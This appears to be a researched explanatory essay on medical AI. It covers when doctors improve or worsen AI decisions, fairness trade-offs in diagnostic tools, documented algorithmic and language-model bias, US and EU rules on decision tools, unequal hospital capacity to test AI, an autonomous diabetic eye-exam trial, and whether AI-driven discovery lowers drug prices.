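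Their best evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Such an AI makes ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects four of them improves accuracy only if she changes fewer than four of the 9,990 correct answers to wrong ones.

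The essay has important weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" in real practice. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. In the trial at Penda's clinics, for example, better-rated treatment plans did not clearly make patients healthier. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

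The results of people working with AI also depend on the rules for overriding it, which the average result doesn't show. AIM-NASH's two-point rule, for example, gave pathologists little chance to make its scores worse. A hospital could similarly allow doctors to override the AI only on the basis of information it lacked, such as a new symptom or the patient's wishes. That would prevent many harmful overrides and keep the decisions that Parsons and Rodman most want to protect.

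Emanuel accepts that nobody has settled who would be responsible when an autonomous system makes a mistake. The medical reference service epocrates notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. Utah has tried making Doctronic responsible for its system. A company that wants to remove the doctor from a decision should take on the doctor's liability and pay for independent monitoring. Otherwise, it could profit from claiming that its AI is more accurate than a doctor without having to check whether that is still true.

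## When errors fall unequally on patient groups

An AI tool can be more accurate than doctors on average but less accurate for some patients. Suppose a developer tests a scan-reading tool on 1,000 people with scarred lungs. The tool finds the scarring in 810 of the 900 people in one group (90%) and in 60 of the 100 people in another (60%). Its overall sensitivity is 87%. If it found the scarring in only 40 of the 100 people in the smaller group, its overall sensitivity would drop by two points, to 85%.

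If Helen belongs to the smaller group, the 87% is a poor guide to how well the tool will read her scan. Her radiologist could narrow or widen the gap, depending on how many of the tool's errors in that group the radiologist catches.

### Two definitions of fairness

Equal sensitivity means that a tool finds the same share of sick people in each group. Equal calibration means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the disease, whichever group they are in. If 60% of people with a high score in one group have the disease, so do 60% of those with a high score in the other. Both are reasonable demands, but a tool may be unable to meet both when the disease is more common in one group.

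| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 300 | 150 |
| High scores (60% have the disease) | 400, including 240 sick people | 100, including 60 sick people |
| Low scores (10% have the disease) | 600, including 60 sick people | 900, including 90 sick people |
| Sensitivity if the hospital flags high scores | 80% | 40% |

The scores are equally calibrated in both groups, yet the tool finds twice the share of sick people in group A as in group B. To find 80% of the sick people in group B, the hospital would have to find 60 more of those with low scores. Only one in ten people with a low score is sick, so it would have to flag about 600 more people. Only 17% of the people flagged in group B would then be sick, compared with 60% in group A.

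With these scores, the hospital could equalise both measures only by ignoring at least half of the high scores in group A, which would harm sick people there. A tool that better separated sick from healthy people in group B would reduce the conflict between the two measures.

The choice between the measures should depend on what happens after a patient is flagged. If a missed case could be fatal and the next step is a cheap blood test, equal sensitivity matters more. If the next step is a lung biopsy, equal sensitivity would mean hundreds of unnecessary biopsies in group B.

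### The algorithm that predicted cost

A tool can also be well calibrated but predict the wrong thing. Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software scored patients by the predicted cost of their care over the next year. The hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

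The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

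The scores understated Black patients' needs because their care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two people have equally bad lungs, but one sees a specialist every month and the other cannot get time off work. The second person costs less, so software that predicts cost ranks her lower. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients as possible causes of the lower spending. The software was biased even though its developer had excluded race from the inputs.

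The study's best-known result is that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients using health data from the year being predicted, data that no real algorithm would have in advance. The new models the researchers trained are a better guide to what changing the target can achieve. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic conditions.

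The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the software's prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, so it did not measure whether anyone received better care. The researchers and the developer planned to include such improvements in a later version. In October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Federal rules on such tools followed in 2024.

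### Whether reviewers close the gap

Doctors at the hospital could have corrected the software's errors, because they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The doctors closed about a tenth of that gap, and this difference could be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors may have had less influence than these figures suggest.

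A doctor who considers one patient at a time can hardly see that the software underrates a whole group. Clinicians can also miss a much cruder bias. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Advice from a sound model raised it by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a biased model lowered it by about 11. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the harm.

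The form of the advice may matter more. In an experiment that Adam and colleagues reported in *Communications Medicine* in 2022, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a mental health crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased. This supports showing clinicians a finding without a recommended action, although the experiment covered one unusual kind of decision.

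Even an AI that is equally accurate for every patient group can widen the gap in physicians' accuracy between groups. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries on 364 photographs of skin diseases. Each physician listed up to three diagnoses and then saw an AI's suggestion. Without help, dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19%. Both were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The gap was seven points for primary care physicians who saw mostly or only White patients.

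The basic version of the AI was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, it raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians. But it widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

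Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so are less able to judge the AI's suggestions. In the formula for review, d and f can differ between groups of patients even when the AI's error rate does not. A hospital that tested only the AI would have missed the problem.

The physicians worked from a single photograph and could not examine the patient or ask questions, so the gap might be smaller in a clinic. By the study's estimates, the AI's help probably still improved accuracy on dark skin, though by less than on light skin. The tool could therefore benefit patients with dark skin while widening the gap in accuracy between them and patients with light skin.

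### Changing only the patient's description

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing a patient's stated race, income or housing while keeping the medical details the same. Omar and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, giving nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions, one with no demographic description and 31 with different ones, which produced more than 1.7 million answers.

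The models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate.

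This kind of bias is very hard for a reviewer to catch. If a model recommends a simple X-ray for a poor patient, the doctor may find that reasonable. She cannot see that the model would have recommended a CT scan for a rich patient with the same symptoms.

Some differences are justified. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan, for example, so clinicians have to decide which changes make medical sense. The test also uses explicit labels, while a real record can reveal a patient's circumstances through an address, a type of insurance or a doctor's choice of words. Newer models have replaced the nine in the study, and their biases may differ. A hospital can run the test cheaply on its own model, using old cases and without involving patients, and should repeat it after each update.

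### Duties in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patients' care. DLA Piper (2024) explains that hospitals and other organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the rule covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software. The duties fall on the organisation that uses a tool because, as HHS has explained in a letter, its civil rights office regulates how providers use these tools, not the tools themselves.

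A tool's inputs don't reliably show whether it is biased. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, but a hospital would still have to identify it because it used age and sex. A version without those inputs could have the same racial gap, yet the duty would not apply to it. Imaging models can also infer a patient's race from a scan when clinicians cannot, as Bailo, Nittari and colleagues (2026) note in *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World*. The rule's general ban on discrimination still covers such tools, but hospitals have no specific duty to look for them.

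The duties remain in force, although a federal court in October 2025 struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those affected. HHS also promised to keep enforcing the rule's protections on race, national origin, age and disability.

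Enforcement became less predictable in July 2026, when HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Under that standard, an organisation could break the rules by using a method that harmed one group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

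LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS or a court might interpret Section 1557 the same way. That would leave little protection against software like the cost algorithm, which produced a large racial gap through a choice that seemed reasonable.

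Federal transparency rules have also required developers of certified health record software, since January 2025, to give users information about the predictive models they supply. This includes whether a model uses race or sex as an input, how the developer assessed fairness, and how the model performed in outside tests. In December 2025 HHS proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital that wants the information would be wise to ask for it in its contracts.

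### Sensitive data in the EU

Checking whether a tool works less well for an ethnic group requires knowing which patients belong to it. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 regulation extended this permission to AI systems and models more widely.

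The permission comes with safeguards. An organisation must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. It must also pseudonymise the data, control who can see them, limit how it shares them and delete them on time.

Orrick notes that the change does not oblige anyone to test for bias. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but this duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Permission also has limited use for a hospital that has never recorded its patients' ethnicity. The hospital would have to ask them, and some would reasonably want to know who else might see their answers.

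### Remedies and their costs

When a tool predicts the wrong thing, changing its target is the best remedy because it can help the neglected group without a separate rule for each race. But the change makes the tool less useful to a hospital that also wants to save money. In the experiments by Obermeyer and colleagues, the patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the model that predicted chronic conditions. The new target can also be biased. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs, so counting diagnoses may still understate her needs.

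Testing each group separately reveals gaps that an average does not show, but it requires many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity, a hospital needs about 200 people with the disease in each group. In the Swedish mammography trial, about eight in every 1,000 women screened with AI had a cancer that doctors found at screening or afterwards. At that rate, the test would require about 25,000 women from each group. Few hospitals could manage this alone, so developers or national screening programmes would have to combine their data. The test should also include the clinicians who will use the tool.

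Separate thresholds can equalise sensitivity immediately, without a new model. In the example with groups A and B, finding 60 more sick people required about 600 more flags. Bailo and colleagues warn that such adjustments often reduce accuracy or move errors to other groups. They recommend "levelling up", or improving results for the disadvantaged group without making them worse for anyone else. In the United States, thresholds based on race would also carry a legal risk. According to LeadingAge, the July 2026 rule removed a provision that had let organisations give race special consideration to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

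A hospital can also refuse to use a tool on patient groups it hasn't been tested on. This protects those patients from unknown errors, but it denies them any benefit and produces no evidence about whether the tool would work for them. In the skin-disease study, withholding the AI from patients with dark skin would probably have left them with less accurate diagnoses. Refusal makes more sense when a specialist is available or when the tool would act without review. The hospital can meanwhile gather this evidence through a silent deployment, so the refusal need not be permanent.

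## Who gets access to the benefits

Even an AI tool that is equally accurate for every group helps only the patients it reaches. Whether Helen benefits depends partly on whose DNA researchers studied when they chose her drug's target and on what the drug costs. It also depends on whether her hospital can afford to test its software and there are enough clinicians to review it.

### Ancestry in research data

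Drug companies look for targets partly through genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many thousands of people for variants linked to a disease. If people who inherit a weak version of a protein rarely develop scarred lungs, a drug that blocks the protein might protect others.

Most of this DNA comes from a few populations. According to Gupta (2025), 90% of participants in the discovery stage of genomic studies in 2023 were of European descent. The United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland accounted for 72% of the people in the world's biobanks, which store samples and health data for research. The science site Genetic Literacy Project cites a University of Oxford tracker that puts the European share at nearly 96%, and the African American and Afro-Caribbean share at 0.18%. These figures depend on the counting method, because researchers reuse large biobanks and may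 count the same volunteer many times.

Suppose lung scarring normally affects 1% of people, and a genetic variant that halves the risk is carried by 2% of one population but almost nobody elsewhere. If that population supplies 4% of a database of 100,000 people, the database contains about 80 carriers. Researchers would expect 0.8 cases among them without the protection and 0.4 with it, so they could not detect the effect. If the population supplied half of a database of a million people, there would be 10,000 carriers, with about 50 cases instead of 100. Neither an AI model that ranks drug targets nor a biologist who reviews its ranking could find the protein linked to the variant using the first database.

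LIDo, a doctoral training programme in London, describes a damaging variant of the gene TNNT2 that raises the risk of heart failure. Researchers found it in a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people, and could not have detected it by studying only people of European ancestry.

Gaps in the data also weaken predictions about individuals. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk. LIDo reports that scores developed in people of European ancestry can be up to 4.9 times less accurate in other populations. A score that explained 10% of the variation in risk in one group might explain only 2% in another. If a company used a similar score to pick the patients most likely to respond to a drug, its choices in the second group would be almost random, and the drug might wrongly appear less effective there.

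Newer biobanks have begun to include more people of non-European ancestry. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘You learn a lot when you include individuals of non-European populations’* (2024) describes a study of nearly 636,000 US veterans that found about 26,000 links between variants and traits. Most were detectable regardless of ancestry, which suggests that many drug targets found in Europeans matter for other people too. Studies limited to Europeans miss the most when variants are rare in Europe. In an earlier count of published studies, people of African ancestry made up only 2.4% of participants but contributed 7% of the associations, so recruiting more of them is an efficient way to find new associations.

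In June 2026 Our Future Health, a UK biobank, let researchers apply for genetic ancestry data on 755,000 participants (*How access to new ancestry data will help to tackle disease*, 2026), but that total does not show how many have non-European ancestry. Taxpayers fund the veterans' project, while government, charities and companies share the cost of Our Future Health. Good evidence shows that wider recruitment reveals new variants, but it will take many years to learn how many lead to drugs.

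### Which hospitals test their AI

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, within their electronic records. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of these hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, up from 63% in 2023. The share that had tested for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Some hospitals did not know whether they had tested their models (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias).

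*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. A third did none of these for most of their models.

The largest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a multi-hospital system. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates made by multiplying Chang and colleagues' figures.

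| 2024 | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
| Of these, tested most or all models for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Of these, tested most or all models for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Of all hospitals, use AI and tested most of it for accuracy | 15% | 65% |
| Of all hospitals, use AI without such testing | 22% | 21% |

Independent hospitals are therefore far less likely than others to use AI that they have tested for accuracy, but about as likely to use AI that they have mostly not tested, so their patients mainly miss out on the benefits. The figures may make both groups look better than they are, because hospitals described their own practices and only about half of those invited replied. Hospitals could also count tests that covered only the software and not the clinicians using it.

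AI use has since grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share with generative AI built into their records system rose from 32% to 61% in a year. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals that belonged to a health system were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than independent ones, and hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely to use it than others. Small rural hospitals lagged in adopting predictive AI, but not clearly in adopting generative AI. Generative AI is harder to test because researchers are still working out how to do it.

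### Local testing and shared testing

In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, Price (2022) argues that hospitals have to do some of the testing because an AI tool can work in one hospital and fail in another. But Price calls relying on every hospital to build its own testing system "a recipe for failure." At Duke, clinicians first define what a model should achieve. Staff then test it on past and current data, run it in the background, and study it prospectively before it can enter routine care. The University of Michigan runs models in the background for at least six months, and the committee members who oversee this generally have other jobs.

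Few hospitals could afford to vet complex algorithms. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor I. Glenn Cohen says that people at large health systems put the cost of vetting one such algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. Even with the money, rural providers often have too little data, or data of too poor quality, for robust tests, according to the review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*.

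Price proposes two remedies. Hospitals could hand some of the work to outside organisations, and policymakers could pay for the equipment, data and procedures that hospitals need for the rest. If 100 hospitals each spend $300,000 vetting the same tool, the total is $30 million. If one laboratory instead does the common part for $500,000 and each hospital spends $30,000 on local checks, the total is $3.5 million. The saving would be smaller for a sepsis model than for a tool that reads standard photographs, because a sepsis model depends heavily on how each hospital treats patients and keeps records.

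The main US attempt at shared testing failed over such practical questions. The Coalition for Health AI, which co-wrote the voluntary guidance for hospitals, planned a national network of about 30 "assurance labs". Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in October 2024 the coalition's members were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. The coalition dropped the idea in early 2025 and turned to helping hospitals manage the AI they already had. In October 2025, two senior health officials wrote that the government would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

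Developers could pay for the testing, but a laboratory that depends on their fees has a reason to pass their products. If hospitals paid by subscription, the poorest might not join. Public money avoids both problems and suits the shared part of the work, since all hospitals benefit from the results and none has reason to pay for them alone. The argument for shared testing so far is that it avoids duplicated work, because no national network has operated long enough to show that it makes patients safer. In one small version that did go ahead, a company called BeeKeeper AI tests heart-failure models from different developers on data from two medical schools.

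### An eye examination without a reviewer

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Early treatment often prevents this, but many patients never have the recommended examination. In 2018 the FDA authorised an autonomous system called IDx-DR to perform this examination on adults. A staff member at the clinic photographs the retina, and within a minute, without a doctor reading the photographs first, the software refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another test in 12 months, or reports that the photographs are not good enough. In the main adult trial, the system correctly identified 87% of people with retinal disease and 91% of those without it.

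The ACCESS trial tested the system on people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. Researchers randomly assigned 164 patients either to an AI examination during their visit or to a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why it mattered. About 35% of the participants were Black, and 47% had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

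| Within six months | AI examination | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye examination | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 83 (22%) |
| Had an abnormal result | 25 | 0 |
| Saw an eye professional after referral | 16 of 25 (64%) | 18 of 83 (22%) |

Patients in the AI group had the examination as soon as they joined the trial, which makes their high completion rate less impressive. The follow-up rates also aren't directly comparable, because the 25 patients due for follow-up in the AI group had just received an abnormal result from the software, while most of the referral group had no reason to think anything was wrong. About the same number of people saw an eye professional in each group, but everyone who did in the AI group had an abnormal result.

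Modern Retina's *AI–driven eye exams boost screening rates for youth with diabetes* reports that the US National Eye Institute and a diabetes charity funded the trial. One of the trial's authors, Michael Abràmoff, founded the company that makes the AI software.

### Whether required review withholds care

Price told Michigan Law that if a tool does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check each answer, "you just lost the value of the tool". The trial allows a rough test of this claim. Suppose 100 patients with diabetes have eye disease. If 22% of patients attend after a referral, about 22 of them reach a specialist. If the AI examines all 100, finds 87 of the cases, and 64% of those patients follow up, about 56 reach a specialist. At the same follow-up rates, the AI could miss nearly two-thirds of the cases and still get as many patients to a specialist as referral does.

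But a clinic could also take the photographs and have a specialist read them remotely, which would keep the reviewer without requiring an extra visit for healthy patients. Follow-up after remote screening was only 5–30% in earlier studies, so even if the specialist found all 100 cases, at most 30 of these patients would get into care. Faster results seem to help. In another randomised trial, follow-up was 30% higher when patients got results on the spot than when they waited three to five days. ACCESS did not test remote reading, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from removing the reviewer and how much from putting a camera in the clinic.

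The opposing claim is that waiving review gives poorer patients less protection. ACCESS provides limited reassurance, because a retina specialist checked every photograph afterwards, since the software was not authorised for this age group. Judging by the specialist's readings, about 10 of the 25 patients with abnormal results had the disease, the other 15 results were false alarms, and the AI missed nobody. But with only 10 true cases, the software's real miss rate could be as high as 26%.

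Nine of the 25 patients had not seen an eye professional six months later. They were more likely to be Black or to have Medicaid, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Having someone book the visit and arrange transport might have helped them get an appointment, but requiring a doctor to approve the AI's answer would not have.

Both claims are partly right. Requiring review can leave patients without care when the realistic alternative is no examination, but a shortage of doctors does not make software more accurate. The eye examination is an unusually favourable case because the software answers one narrow question from a standard photograph. Utah's argument about access to prescriptions also starts from a shortage of doctors, but the software used there may not have the result of the relevant kidney test. Nairobi clinics that use AI Consult took a middle course by leaving decisions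 to clinical officers and having AI check those decisions.

Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have very large patient loads, so a safeguard that assumes someone is always available may not work in practice. They propose that communities govern these tools and have the authority to suspend harmful ones. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's proposal to test AI with minimal supervision before sale and audit random samples afterwards. Price's approach is the better basis for waiving review because it measures how the tool performs in the conditions where poorer patients will encounter it. Developers can pay for the first test, but the audits need outside money because the clinics with the fewest specialists are often the least able to monitor software.

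### Whether cheaper discovery lowers drug prices

Using AI to make drugs cheaper to discover will not necessarily lower their prices. By the time a company sets a price, it has already spent the research money, and while the patent lasts it generally charges what insurers and health systems will pay. Discovery is also only part of the cost of developing a drug. If a drug costs $2 billion to develop, including failures, and finding the molecule accounts for a fifth of that, halving the cost of that stage would save $200 million, or 10% of the total.

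Prices could still fall if cheaper discovery led several companies to develop competing drugs for the same disease. It is too early to know. Rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for lung scarring, is still in phase 3 trials and has no established price.

Cheaper discovery may do more for diseases that companies neglect, because charities and public agencies work with fixed budgets. A foundation with $50 million can pay for five candidate molecules at $10 million each, or 25 at $2 million each. But every promising candidate then needs clinical trials, and someone has to make and sell the drug.

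Resistant bacteria make new antibiotics valuable, but doctors hold them in reserve to slow further resistance, so few patients take them. *Generative AI Antibiotic Discovery*, an article by the software company IntuitionLabs, reports that sales of a new antibiotic are often no more than $11 million a year, while a company needs over $300 million to make a sustainable profit. These figures are rough, but a gap that large would remain even if discovery cost nothing.

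The non-profit company Phare Bio leads an AI project called TARGET. According to the US health research agency ARPA-H, one kind of model will identify molecules with antibiotic potential, while generative AI will widen the pool of candidates. Phare Bio announced that ARPA-H would provide up to $27 million, and it also has money from Google's charitable arm and other donors. The company plans to bring more than a dozen new antibiotics into preclinical work and build an open database for antibiotic discovery. It is also making its AI models public.

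Public funding has changed what researchers look for, but $27 million is not enough to take a dozen antibiotics through trials. In a separate partnership, Phare Bio designs molecules to a set specification, the drug company Basilea develops them, and Phare Bio receives payments if they succeed. Open models may help other laboratories find candidates, but they don't determine what Basilea charges for a finished drug.

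Funders can also influence access by attaching licensing conditions, such as a price limit or a duty to supply poorer countries. Health systems can influence it by committing to buy a drug, for example by paying a fixed annual fee however few patients need it.

| Remedy | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public and charitable funding | Taxpayers and donors, before anyone knows whether a drug will work | It has paid for AI models and candidates; TARGET has yet to prove that these become usable antibiotics |
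| Licensing conditions | The company, through lower revenue; the funder too, if partners offer less for the rights | Shared patent licences have let generic manufacturers supply HIV drugs to many poorer countries; antibiotics offer less revenue to bargain over |
| Purchase commitments | Health systems, mostly after a drug has proved useful | England has paid fixed annual fees for two antibiotics since 2022; whether such fees lead companies to develop new ones is harder to establish |

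For antibiotics, a purchase commitment addresses the largest obstacle, low sales, and costs the public little if the research fails. For a drug that will sell well in rich countries, licensing conditions are more useful, because the company can accept a low price elsewhere and still make a profit. Either way, a funder should settle the conditions before it pays the grant, because it will have much less bargaining power once another company owns the rights to a promising molecule.
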